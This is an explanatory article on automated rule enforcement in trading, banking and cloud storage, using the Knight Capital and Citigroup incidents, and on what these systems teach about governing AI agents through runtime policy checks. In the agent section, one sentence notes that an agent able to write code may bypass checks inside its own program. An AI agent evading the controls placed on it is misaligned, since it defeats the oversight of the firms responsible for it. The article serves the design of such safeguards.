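# Automated compliance enforcement in finance, cybersecurity and cloud computing, and its lessons for governing AI agents

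## What automated rule enforcement is and where it already runs

Automated enforcement is the use of software to check conduct against a rule and to block, flag, report or correct violations without a person deciding each case. Banks, stockbrokers, corporate security teams and cloud computing companies have relied on such software for years because their staff could not review every payment, order and access request that passes through their systems. People who work on AI have recently taken an interest in the practice because companies have begun to give work to AI agents. These are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions through software tools, such as sending a payment or changing a file, and they can take many such actions before anyone reviews them.

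Specialists use the word "control" for any measure meant to ensure that a rule is followed, including staff training and locked doors. Automated enforcement consists of the controls that software carries out.

### Three cases

A trader at an investment fund who wants to buy 10,000 shares at $20 each might type 1,000,000 by mistake, turning a $200,000 order into a $20 million one. If the fund trades through a broker, a program on the broker's computers can stop the order before it reaches the exchange. The program multiplies the price by the number of shares and rejects the order if the result exceeds a maximum the broker has set, say $5 million. The broker Matrix Executions describes the same calculation for its own limit on order value.

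The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has required US brokers to run checks of this kind since 2011, in large part because of the speed of automated trading. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule, describes a hypothetical faulty trading program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth a total of $720 million. A $5 million limit on single orders would not stop any of them, because each is worth only $6,000. The text of the rule, which LegalFix reproduces, therefore also requires limits on a customer's total exposure, and checks on orders over a short period as well as one by one.

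The second case is slower. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, and people who want to avoid the report split their cash into smaller deposits, which is called structuring. Suppose a customer deposits $9,000 on Monday, $9,500 on Tuesday and $8,800 on Wednesday. Each deposit is below $10,000, but they total $27,300. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the common manual for US bank examiners, lists filters for catching structuring. One picks out cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, and another picks out small ones of perhaps $3,000 that add up to $30,000 over 15 days. It also gives an example of a filter that would miss this customer's deposits, because it flags only daily cash totals above $10,000.

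When a filter matches, the software only raises an alert, and the deposits have already gone through. An investigator then reviews the account and may find an innocent explanation, such as a café having a good week. If the activity still looks suspicious, a designated person or committee decides whether to file a report with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau. Nobody at the bank may tell the customer about the report.

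The third case comes from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, whose storage service S3 keeps customers' files in containers called buckets. A developer wants to share some files with a partner company, so she writes a bucket policy, a short text that states who may do what with the bucket. She grants access to everyone because that is the quickest way to make the sharing work. Her employer has turned on a setting that blocks public policies, so S3 rejects her request and leaves the bucket unchanged. AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* explains that S3 treats a new policy as public unless it grants access only to fixed values, such as a particular account or private network. A policy open to any network whose identifier matches "vpc-*" counts as public because the asterisk matches them all, while the same policy limited to the network "vpc-91237329" does not.

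### The common sequence

The cases have little in common as businesses, but the work runs through the same six steps in each.

| Step | Oversized order | Run of cash deposits | Public data store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | No order above the broker's maximum value | Flag repeated cash deposits just under $10,000 | No policy that grants public access |
| Observation | Price and number of shares | Deposits over several days | Text of the proposed policy |
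| Decision | Is the value above the limit? | Does the pattern match a filter? | Does any grant go beyond fixed values? |
| Action | Software rejects the order | Software alerts an investigator | Software rejects the request |
| Record | Trade reports to surveillance staff; documents that justify the limits | Any report filed, with its supporting papers, for five years | Audit log of enforcement actions |
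| Review | At least yearly, with the chief executive's certification | Periodic tests of the filters; independent validation | Tools that point out buckets already public |

The broker and S3 use preventive checks, which run before an action takes effect and can stop it. The bank uses a detective check, which runs afterwards and can only flag, report or repair. Only a preventive check helps with an order that will execute within milliseconds, but such a check has to rely on the facts available when it runs. On Monday the bank knows of one $9,000 deposit, which is lawful and probably innocent, and the pattern does not exist until Tuesday or Wednesday. Many firms use both kinds of check. The SEC's rule, for instance, requires checks before the trade and immediate reports of completed trades to the broker's surveillance staff.

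Engineers split the middle of the sequence between two components. A policy engine takes a request and a set of written policies and returns a decision, such as allow or deny. An enforcement point carries out that decision by letting the action through or blocking it. The *Glossary* from NIST, the US government's standards institute, makes the same distinction for systems that control access to data. The two components can fail separately. Even if the engine decides correctly on every request it receives, other requests may go through unchecked if their route has no enforcement point.

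Record-keeping and review get less attention than the block itself, and supervisors keep finding them neglected. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees US brokers, publishes the faults its examiners find. *Market Access Rule*, a chapter of its December 2025 annual report, describes firms that could not show why their limits were reasonable, and firms whose yearly review had no inventory of the systems and thresholds it was supposed to cover. It also describes firms that had no adequate procedure for changing a customer's limit during the day and restoring the old value afterwards. At such a firm, a temporary limit may stay in place by mistake, and the automated check would then enforce the wrong limit.

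### Errors and gaps

Automated enforcement can raise a false alarm, by flagging or blocking a permitted action or an innocent party, or it can miss a violation, by neither flagging nor blocking it. Suppose a bank's software checks 10,000 accounts, 20 of which belong to money launderers. The base rate, the share of checked cases that are real violations, is then 0.2 percent. If the software flags 100 accounts and is right about 15 of them, it has produced 85 false alarms and 5 misses. Its precision, the share of alerts that are real violations, is 15 percent. Low precision is normal wherever violations are rare, even with quite accurate software.

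Suppose the bank also has 2,500 accounts at a smaller rival it bought last year, stored on old computers that the software cannot read. Coverage is the share of relevant activity that gets checked, and here, counted in accounts, it is 80 percent. Any launderers among the 2,500 are also missed, but an error rate measured on the other 10,000 accounts will not include them.

Poor coverage has been a problem in both trading and cloud storage. Before the 2010 rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's own identifier, without any checks. The SEC cited a press estimate that 38 percent of average daily US stock trading volume was sent this way. The rule effectively prohibited this, yet FINRA still finds brokers that leave certain types of order out of their price checks. According to AWS's *ACCT.08*, Amazon's block is on by default only for buckets created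 since 28 April 2023, so the owner of an older bucket has to turn it on. Even then, the setting that rejects new public policies leaves existing ones in force, so a bucket that was already open stays open unless the owner also uses a second setting that restricts access.

Precision is also hard to measure, because somebody has to find out which alerts were right. A US bank doesn't have to establish that a crime took place before it files a report, because investigation is the job of law enforcement. It can therefore count how many alerts led to a report, but usually not how many reports concerned a criminal. The broker's $5 million limit exists to catch mistakes, so a fund that really did want $20 million of stock would regard the rejection as a false alarm, even though its order indisputably exceeded the limit.

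### Who writes the rule, who runs the check and who pays

In finance, the regulated firm generally runs the checks on itself. The SEC requires brokers to have limits, and each broker chooses the numbers. With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep the checks under its "direct and exclusive control". It is legally responsible for all trading under its identifier, including its customers' trading. FINRA has therefore criticised firms for having limits that make no sense for their business and for letting an exchange set the limits without their input.

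Banks are in much the same position. They choose their own filters and thresholds, and government examiners check whether the filters are reasonable, whether someone independent has validated the programming, and who can change it. The examiners mostly judge the process. Under the FFIEC manual, they should not criticize a bank that followed its established procedures and decided against filing a report, unless the failure to file was significant or there is evidence of bad faith.

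Regulators can penalize a firm for a weak control even when nobody intended harm. *Renaissance at market speed* (Rathi, 2026), a speech by the chief executive of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes how the FCA fined a Citigroup company £27.7 million for failures of systems and controls that allowed a trader to sell $1.4 billion of European shares in error. The accounting firm CLA quotes a 2006 FinCEN penalty order against Foster Bank, whose log of large cash transactions did not let managers add up a customer's activity over several days, the same fault as in the cash filter described earlier. US law also protects banks from civil suits over the reports they do file. A bank that wants to avoid legal trouble therefore has good reason to report too much rather than too little.

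Like the banks and brokers, corporate security teams mostly run checks on their own company's machines and then show the results to auditors or regulators. In the cloud case, however, Amazon defines what "public" means and runs the check, while the customer decides whether the check applies and to which buckets. No regulator wrote this rule. If the customer leaves the block off and its files leak, the customer is usually responsible, both to its own clients and under data protection law.

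Cloud users can sometimes disable a rule that applies to them. A user with permission to edit a bucket's policy, for example, can write a policy that lets her switch off that bucket's block. AWS therefore advises customers to apply the block to the whole account, where a change to one bucket's policy cannot undo it.

### Why AI agents bring these systems to mind

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, define an agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and carries out a sequence of actions, with a language model choosing the actions, their order and their number as it goes. An agent asked to prepare a quarterly report might read the customer database, fetch competitors' prices from the web, draw some charts and email the result. Given the same task again, it might act differently. The sequences they have seen range from a handful of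 steps to thousands.

Nobody expects people to approve every step an agent takes, because the reviews would take too long. If a company had 200 agents that each performed 500 actions a day, reviewing those 100,000 actions at 30 seconds each would take 833 hours, or the full working day of about 104 people. Rathi made the same point to an audience of traders: "at market speed, you can't have a human approving every decision". Kaptein and colleagues add that a reviewer under time pressure may approve requests without checking them properly, and that an agent may have broken a rule well before it reaches the step that needs approval. They still want human approval for some actions, which software would select.

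In a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026, 80 percent of the 105 financial firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Some firms use them for more than support, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that banks now use agents to initiate transactions, move money and make investment decisions. Under FCA guidance of 24 November 2026, the firm and its senior managers remain responsible even when another company supplied the agent, as The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* sets out.

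The technical methods also carry over, at least in principle. TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk* describes companies taking policy engines and machine-readable policy languages from cloud computing and placing them where an agent calls its tools, so that the engine evaluates each request before it runs. Amazon's lesson about settings applies more strongly here, because an agent that can write code may be able to bypass any check inside its own program.

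Violations that do not show up in any single action are harder to catch. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a confidential database and then emails someone outside the company. Either step alone may be fine, but the two together may be a leak. The bank's deposit filter already applies this kind of rule, but only after the event, and it leaves the judgement to investigators who have days or weeks. The broker's and Amazon's checks are fast enough to stop an action, but at most they keep something like a running total of earlier ones. An agent that moves money or handles secrets seems to need a check that is equally fast and also uses a long record of earlier actions, which none of the three cases provides.

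Some legal scholars would nonetheless rely on automation soon. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) suggests AI regulations that take effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying with them. Whether such trust is reasonable depends on how reliable automated enforcement has been where it already runs, and on which of its methods still work when the rules apply to an AI agent.

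## Turning a written rule into a check a computer can run

The rules covering the oversized order, the split deposits and the public bucket were all first written in ordinary language. Before software can apply such a rule, people have to decide what its words refer to in the data, and those decisions largely determine whom the software catches. "Report cash deposits split to avoid the $10,000 threshold" requires many more of these decisions than "Reject any order above $5 million", though it is hardly longer.

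### One rule, two filters

A programmer at the bank would start by defining the terms of the deposit rule. "Deposits" could mean payments into one account or all of a customer's accounts, and perhaps her husband's too. Then the programmer needs data to represent those terms. The bank's records show the amount, date and account of each deposit but not the customer's purpose in splitting the money, so the programmer has to pick something visible that tends to go along with that purpose, and set an amount and a period of time for it. The programmer must also decide whether a customer who keeps splitting deposits sets off one alert or a new one every day, and whether to exempt anyone, such as shops that take in a lot of cash.

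Two careful programmers might arrive at these filters:

| Choice | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits that count | Cash deposits of $10,000 or less, in all the customer's accounts | Cash deposits between $7,000 and $10,000, in all the customer's accounts |
| Threshold | Total above $10,000 | Three deposits |
| Time window | Any five days in a row | Any 30 days in a row |
| Repeats | A new alert every day that the total is above the threshold | At most one alert a month |
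| Exceptions | None | None |

Both filters are defensible. Filter A is based on the word "split" and selects money that could have been deposited in a single reportable sum. Filter B is based on the words "to avoid", since people who know about the threshold tend to stay just under it.

Suppose a customer deposits $9,500 on 3 March, 12 March and 21 March. Filter A raises no alert because no five-day period contains more than one deposit, so its total never exceeds $9,500. Filter B flags her because it counts three deposits in its range within 19 days. If another customer deposits $4,000 on each of three consecutive days, the $12,000 total triggers Filter A, but each deposit is too small for Filter B to count. The bank could catch both customers by running both filters, but its investigators would also receive the false alarms from both.

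The number of alerts also depends on how the programmer handles repeats. If a café deposits $4,000 in cash every day, its total goes above $10,000 on the third day and stays there, so Filter A produces eight alerts in the first ten days. If the programmer merged consecutive alerts, there would be one. An exemption for cafés would remove the alerts altogether, but it would also help a money launderer who owns a café.

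### The speed-limit experiment

Speed limits look like a much easier case because both the limit and the speed are numbers. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, an experiment they presented at a conference on robots and law in April 2013. They gave 52 programmers the same driving data and asked each to write a program that counted violations and issued tickets, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers were third-year computer science students at the US military academy at West Point. The data came from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius during an hour-long commute, and the researchers compiled the speed limits along the route by hand. The students had two weeks and worked separately.

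The researchers told one of three groups to implement "the letter of the law" and another to follow its intent. The third received a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had reviewed, and heard it explained aloud.

According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) later wrote in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that, at the upper end, a typical driver could receive more than 500 tickets on the one-hour trip. The police posted at most two cars on that route on any given day, and often none.

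Much of the spread came from how the programmers counted offences. Suppose a sensor records the speed once a second and a car spends ten minutes at 58 miles per hour where the limit is 55. A program that treats each reading as an offence issues 600 tickets. A program that treats an unbroken run of readings as a single offence issues one ticket, and a program that allows a tolerance of 5 miles per hour issues none. The written law didn't specify how to count, because lawmakers had in mind an officer who measures a car's speed once and then stops it. The car also went over the limit on hills, even with its cruise control set to the limit, so a program without any tolerance issued tickets to a driver who was trying to comply.

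The groups had different instructions, so the full range overstates how much programmers given the same instructions would disagree. The participants were also students without legal training. Nobody had established the right number of tickets, so the experiment measured disagreement, not error. When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a secret exemption for herself.

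Police officers also disagree about speeding, but each officer deals with a limited number of drivers, while a program applies one person's reading to everyone. The researchers therefore warned governments against leaving these choices to an outside contractor. They recommended that someone with the authority to make rules decide, that a common body set standards for such systems, and that the code be open to inspection.

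### What a standard loses

Lawyers distinguish rules, which state their conditions precisely, from standards such as "suspicious" or "reasonable", which leave the judgement to whoever applies them. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential account of this difference by the legal scholar Harry Surden, who argues that a body of law suits software to the extent that officials' decisions under it are predictable. Income tax is a good candidate because officials have little leeway, while criminal law is a poor one because decisions often depend on how blameworthy someone was. Some futurists think all law can become code and that losing the ambiguity would be an improvement. Critics reply that most law depends on open-ended reasoning by courts and other institutions, so software could handle only the most mechanical parts.

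To automate a standard, a programmer has to replace it with a proxy, meaning something measurable that usually accompanies what the standard is about. Filters A and B are proxies for "suspicious". An investigator applying the standard can consider any relevant fact, including one nobody anticipated, such as a street festival outside the café, while a filter can use only the facts its author chose. A filter is also easier to evade, because a customer who finds out about Filter B can deposit $6,900 at a time.

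One remedy is to keep applying the original standard alongside its automated proxy. Banks have an investigator review each alert, and FINRA objects when it considers a broker's order limit unreasonable. A company that tells an AI agent to spend only "reasonable" amounts will need a similar arrangement.

Precise rules often contain an unstated standard. Hartzog and colleagues point out that many criminal laws excuse a violation that was necessary to prevent a greater harm, such as speeding to get someone to a hospital. A speed sensor cannot detect whether the driver had such a reason.

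Security requirements also vary in how fully software can check them. Software can fully check a control that requires passwords of at least 12 characters. If a control requires "appropriate" staff training, software can confirm that every employee completed a course, but not that they learned anything from it. Estimates of what share of security controls a company can automate therefore depend on whether partial checks like this one count.

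### Lawyers and language models as translators

An obvious response to the speed-limit experiment is to put a lawyer on the team, and Escher and colleagues tried this. They asked 15 teams to turn an excerpt from the US bankruptcy code into a tool that shows people how the law applies to their circumstances. The excerpt contained both precise and open-ended provisions. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. The researchers recorded more than 100 hours of the work.

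The tools mostly gave wrong legal advice, even when a legal expert had helped to build them. They tended to overstate how strict the law is, and the participants did not notice. Escher and colleagues blame the two professions' different habits of reasoning, and found that the teams had no good method for bridging them. The participants were students working on a short task, so an experienced team with more time might well do better. But the researchers argue that many real projects also have short timelines and staff without training in both fields. Some real systems have had strange faults. Colorado's benefits software, for example, asked food assistance applicants whether they were "beggars", a word that appears nowhere in the relevant law.

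A team that can't see its own errors needs test cases from someone else, with answers that lawyers have already settled. For the deposit rule, these might be 50 invented customers, including the café and the woman with three deposits of $9,500. Before the programmer writes any code, the bank's lawyers would decide which customers the filter should flag.

Some researchers hope that language models will take over much of this work. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that human experts cannot keep up with AI systems that constantly change, and they cite an estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17 percent of a system's total cost. They propose a program called the Inspector, which determines whether an AI system complies with the law, and another called the Mechanic, which fixes any violations the Inspector finds. The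 Inspector could be a language model, a set of hand-written rules or a battery of tests.

The proposal is still a blueprint, and Marino and Lane write that researchers have yet to specify how such programs should behave or how to measure their performance. They describe a set of test data that could fill this gap. They worry most that the Inspector will find a system compliant when it is not, because the Mechanic then repairs nothing. Better legal reasoning alone would not prevent this error, because a system's intended use determines which requirements apply under the AI Act, and an Inspector with wrong or outdated information about that use may apply the wrong ones. If the Inspector instead finds a violation where there is none, the Mechanic may damage a system that already complied.

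Even a simple error rate for a language model requires an agreed answer for each test case. The West Point programmers counted between zero and several hundred speeding violations for the same commute. A model asked to encode the same speed limit might match any of those counts, and no one could score it as right or wrong without first deciding how to count violations.

### Should software enforce every violation?

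Marino and Lane expect automation to bring conduct closer to the letter of the law, and see this as a benefit. Hartzog and colleagues think it is dangerous. Legislators wrote most laws when catching and punishing anyone took effort, and they could assume that the police would ignore many small violations. If software removes that effort, a law becomes much harsher even though its wording hasn't changed.

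Hartzog and colleagues divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and propose that anyone who automates one of these should deliberately keep some human judgement and delay in the others. They give the example of Steve Silva, a police officer in Modesto, California, who reviewed about 40 cases a day from the city's red-light cameras and rejected around 20 percent. Iowa City went further and banned automated traffic tickets unless an officer sees the violation and issues the ticket on the spot. Perfect enforcement would also make it much harder for people to bring about reform by breaking unjust laws, as they have sometimes done.

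Silva's rejections are weaker support for this theory than they seem. He mentioned blurred photographs, drivers he could not identify, large vehicles that blocked the view, and cases that were "just real close". All but the last are problems with the evidence. They are a good reason to have a person check the software's work, but not to forgive people who broke the rule.

The main objection to discretion is that officials don't use it evenly. Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge this, and quote the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh on police officers who stop drivers because of their race, using a traffic violation as a pretext. A camera applies the same threshold to everyone. Another objection is that if nobody wants a rule fully enforced, the legislature should change it. Van Doren, in *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, describes a highway in Maryland where driving at the limit of 55 miles per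 hour would risk a collision from behind. He calls strict laws with weak enforcement "optimal hypocrisy", because they satisfy the activists who demanded them while drivers carry on much as before. Such laws also let the police stop nearly any driver.

A published tolerance solves part of the problem. Red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, which gives every driver the same leniency. It doesn't help a driver rushing to the hospital, so a person still needs to be able to hear appeals.

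Fresno, California, tried near-complete enforcement of its limits on outdoor watering. Browne, Gazze and colleagues studied the attempt in a field experiment, published in 2025 as *Man vs. Machine*. Smart meters can detect water use at forbidden times at almost no extra cost, whereas inspectors have to be there to see it. *Enforcement and Deterrence with Certain Detection*, an earlier version of the study, reports that the researchers randomly assigned 88,905 households to 12 groups with different enforcement methods and fine amounts.

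Fresno punished about one household in 1,000 for breaking its watering rules when it relied on inspectors, and 140 in 1,000 under automated enforcement. Violations fell by 17 percent and water use by 3 percent, while higher fines made little difference. Complaints rose by 1,102 percent. The city suspended the fines, then weakened the watering rules, and finally adopted new rules that practically outlawed automated enforcement and went back to using inspectors, according to a research brief from the Cato Institute (2023).

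The result supports an important point made by Hartzog and colleagues, that people may not accept full enforcement of a rule they tolerated while it was rarely enforced. It also gives some support to those who would change the rule, since the city reconsidered its rules once the meters showed how many people were breaking them. But the city ended up with a milder rule that it enforced unevenly, rather than on everyone. Counts of violations and complaints cannot show whether this was fairer than the automated system.

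Strict enforcement has gone better on some roads. *Data Enforced* (2021) reports that at 29 speed cameras in Washington, DC, the share of passing vehicles ticketed fell from 1.18 percent in the first month to 0.79 percent after a year. Drivers may have learned to slow down only near the cameras, but *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* (2026) cites an estimate that fixed cameras can reduce fatal and injury crashes on major city roads by 47 percent. Enforcement may have gone better here partly because drivers can see the point of preventing a crash more easily than the point of a lawn-watering schedule.

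Fresno might also have kept its system if its fines had been lower. The size of the fine hardly affected how much people watered, so the city could probably have cut fines sharply without losing much of the water savings. But lower fines would not have satisfied residents who objected to the surveillance itself.

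## Stopping a trade before it reaches the market

Unlike Fresno's residents, who fought automated enforcement, the securities industry mostly accepted it. The SEC received 47 letters from brokers, exchanges, investors and others about its plan to require automatic checks on orders, and nearly all the writers supported its goal. Brokers had their own reason to want such checks, since a faulty order can cost far more than a fine. They still had to decide where to put the checks, how high to set the limits and whom to let override them. Bad decisions on these matters cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012 and allowed a Citigroup trader to sell $1.4 billion of shares by mistake in 2022.

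### One order and five checks

SEC Rule 15c3-5, which the industry calls the Market Access Rule, requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that break limits on price, size, duplication, credit and capital (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). The controls must also stop orders that would be illegal, such as an order for a stock that the customer may not trade. The rule's text contains no dollar amounts or percentages.

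Suppose a fund asks its broker to buy 20,000 shares of a stock at no more than $50 each, for a total of at most $1 million. The stock last traded at $49.90, and about 400,000 shares trade on an average day.

The price check compares the fund's maximum with the current market price. Here the maximum is 0.2 percent higher, so the order passes. If the fund had typed $59, the gap would be 18 percent, and a 5 percent limit would stop the order. The size check covers the number of shares, their value and often the order's size as a percentage of a normal day's trading, which here is also 5 percent.

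The duplication check looks for repeated orders for the same stock, in the same direction and quantity, within a short time. Some customers repeat orders on purpose, and a few commenters warned the SEC that brokers would reject genuine orders. The SEC answered that brokers should take each customer's usual trading pattern into account.

Suppose the fund has a credit limit of $10 million. It has already bought $7 million of stock today and has $2.5 million of orders waiting at exchanges. The new order, for $1 million, would bring the total to $10.5 million, so the broker rejects it. If the broker added the new order only to completed purchases, it would get $8 million and accept the order, and the fund would exceed its limit if all the waiting orders went through. The SEC therefore told brokers to count each order when they enter it. Some trading strategies complete only a small share of their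 orders, so a broker may count waiting orders at a discount, as long as it keeps testing whether the discount is accurate. The capital check applies similar arithmetic to the broker's own exposure.

### Knight Capital and the last check

Large orders rarely go to an exchange in one piece. A program called a router splits the customer's order, the "parent", into smaller "child" orders and sends them to several exchanges. A check on the parent order cannot catch a mistake the router makes afterwards, so the last check has to be on the child orders, just before they reach the exchanges.

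Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, had no adequate check at that point. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a faulty software update left an old program on one of the router's eight servers. The program no longer counted the shares it had traded, so it kept sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

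On 1 August 2012, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades within 45 minutes. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion by mistake.

Almost all of Knight's checks for mistaken orders came before the router, and the 212 orders were correct when they passed through those checks. The SEC points out that Knight did not, for example, compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If a customer ordered 1,000 shares, such a check would add up the shares already bought and those in child orders still waiting, and reject any new child order that took the total above 1,000. This would have stopped the faulty program almost at once. The router had a price limit, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as the 212 had.

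An enforced capital limit would also have kept the loss small. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million position limit, but the software that sent orders did not check that limit. The shares totaled $6.65 billion after 45 minutes, which at an even pace is about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic $2 million limit would have taken effect within the first second.

Instead, Knight relied on a monitor called PMON, which showed positions only after the trades had gone through. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but PMON could not block orders. It sent no alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, and its figures that morning were inaccurate.

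Staff had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old program on those servers too.

The Market Access Rule was already in force, and Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied. In that review, Knight mostly listed the existing checks and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

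Even a well-placed check cannot stop orders that bypass it. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles With Nasdaq Over Coding Error That Crashed a Stock* describes a broker that paused orders larger than 40 percent of a stock's average daily volume but exempted orders it routed internally. Because of a coding error, the software treated one trading program as internal although it sent orders to public exchanges. In January 2023 the program sent an order to sell 140,000 shares, which was worth about $18,000 at the starting price but was almost four times the stock's daily volume. The price fell from $0.13 to $0.0002 in under a minute.

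### Citigroup and the 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order screen had one field for the value of the sale and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so this created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

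The trader checked the total, but in a field that relied on an outside price source, which was unavailable. The software used a price of minus 1 instead, so the field showed a value of minus 58,000,000, which is what someone selling $58 million of shares would expect to see. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

A window then appeared with 711 warnings, only the first 18 of them visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, counts 65 hard blocks among them, which the trader could not override. The other 646 were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all with one click. One of these should have shown that the basket exceeded $100 million, but because of the missing price data it showed only that the total value "cannot be found".

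The hard blocks cancelled 58 of the orders. A second window correctly showed the value of the rest as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" to confirm them.

| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system refused | 7 | $7 billion |
| Other controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
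| Remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Citigroup sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The blocks stopped $255 billion before any trading began. The program that handled the remaining $189 billion was designed to spread its sales over the day, which limited the damage. The trader noticed the error and cancelled the orders after 14 minutes. By then a broad index of European shares had fallen just over 4 percent, and Citigroup had lost $48 million.

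The FCA thinks a hard limit on the total value of the basket would have prevented the whole incident. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, but the London desk had none. London's hard limit of $2 billion applied to each order separately, and the 349 orders averaged about $1.3 billion, so most of them passed. This is the same weakness as in the SEC's example of 120,000 small orders.

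Another control suspended trading in a stock after a large price move. Citigroup had raised its threshold from 5 to 15 percent during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident, more than two years later. If the threshold had been reset to 5 percent, the control would have stopped more of the sales.

The staff monitoring trades didn't help much either. One team was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about very large orders. Another team, whose software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, raised the matter by email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined Citigroup £33.9 million, on top of the FCA's fine, and noted that it had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls.

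### Hard blocks, soft blocks and overrides

Making every block a hard one can do damage, because some unusual orders are genuine. In 2018, a client of Citigroup wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part, but they did not see the rejected sale in time. Citigroup bought 2 million shares without selling any, and lost $2.7 million.

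Soft blocks allow such orders, but they depend on someone reading the warning. Citigroup's screen made this unlikely. The law firm Linklaters suggests in *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design* that the screen may even have trained traders to click through warnings. It also left the decision to the trader, who was the person least likely to spot the error, having just checked the total and believed it was right.

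A better screen would show the total value first, sort the warnings by size and ask for a separate decision on the largest. A colleague could also approve any order far above the trader's usual size before it goes out. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) recommends that firms have written steps for handling a soft block, record a reason for each release, and have a supervisor separately review whether the reasons were good. A later review cannot reverse a trade, but it can show that traders release nearly every blocked order. In that case, the limit is probably too low or the traders are not reading the warnings.

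Releasing a paused order can also cause problems. According to FX News Group's *J.P. Morgan Securities to pay $750,000 to Nasdaq and FINRA*, one of the firm's controls paused a client's order in March 2020, and a person reviewed and released it. The trading program then kept using market prices from before the pause and sent more than 80,000 orders in less than a minute. The exchanges returned them unfilled because the prices were wrong.

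J.P. Morgan's hard block for duplicates had a threshold of 50,000 identical messages within two seconds on a single connection. Even if the program had sent all its orders over one connection in 30 seconds, it would have sent only about 5,300 every two seconds.

After the 2022 incident, Citigroup added a hard limit of $4 billion on the value of a basket in London, which would stop a repeat of the $444 billion order. But if a trader adds a zero to a $58 million sale, the resulting $580 million order exceeds only the soft limit of $100 million, which triggers a warning. Citigroup still depends on somebody reading that warning to catch mistakes of this more ordinary size.

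### Choosing a size limit

Many brokers have set limits so high that they stop almost nothing. In April 2021, a client of J.P. Morgan wanted 50 shares at no more than $4,765 each, but entered an order for 4,765 shares at the market price. This turned a purchase of about $240,000 into one of nearly $23 million and pushed the price up by 6 percent. The order would have passed even the lowest of the firm's fixed limits on single orders, which ranged from 100,000 to 9,999,999 shares and from $25 million to $500 million, depending on the desk, trader and client.

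A limit based on a stock's average daily volume adapts better to each stock. Suppose a fund sends its broker 10,000 orders a month. A typical order is 1 percent of the stock's daily volume, so an extra zero would make it 10 percent and two would make it 100 percent. Suppose also that 200 of the fund's genuine orders exceed 5 percent, 40 exceed 8 percent, 4 exceed 20 percent and none exceeds 100 percent.

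| Limit, as a share of daily volume | Genuine orders stopped per month | Typical order with one extra zero | Typical order with two extra zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | Stopped | Stopped |
| 8% | 40 | Stopped | Stopped |
| 20% | 4 | Passes | Stopped |
| 500% | 0 | Passes | Passes |

The broker could set a soft block at 8 percent and a hard block at 20 percent. Staff would then review 36 genuine orders a month, fewer than two per working day. For the four largest orders, the fund would have to ask in advance for a temporary increase, which the broker must remember to reverse. If the fund also adds a zero by mistake once a month, one in 37 soft blocks would catch a real error. With the soft block at 5 percent, only one in 197 would, and staff would soon expect every warning to be a false alarm.

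The 8 percent limit lets some mistakes through. If the fund adds a zero to an order for 0.5 percent of daily volume, the order becomes 5 percent and passes. The broker may accept this, because an order of that size is unlikely to move the price much.
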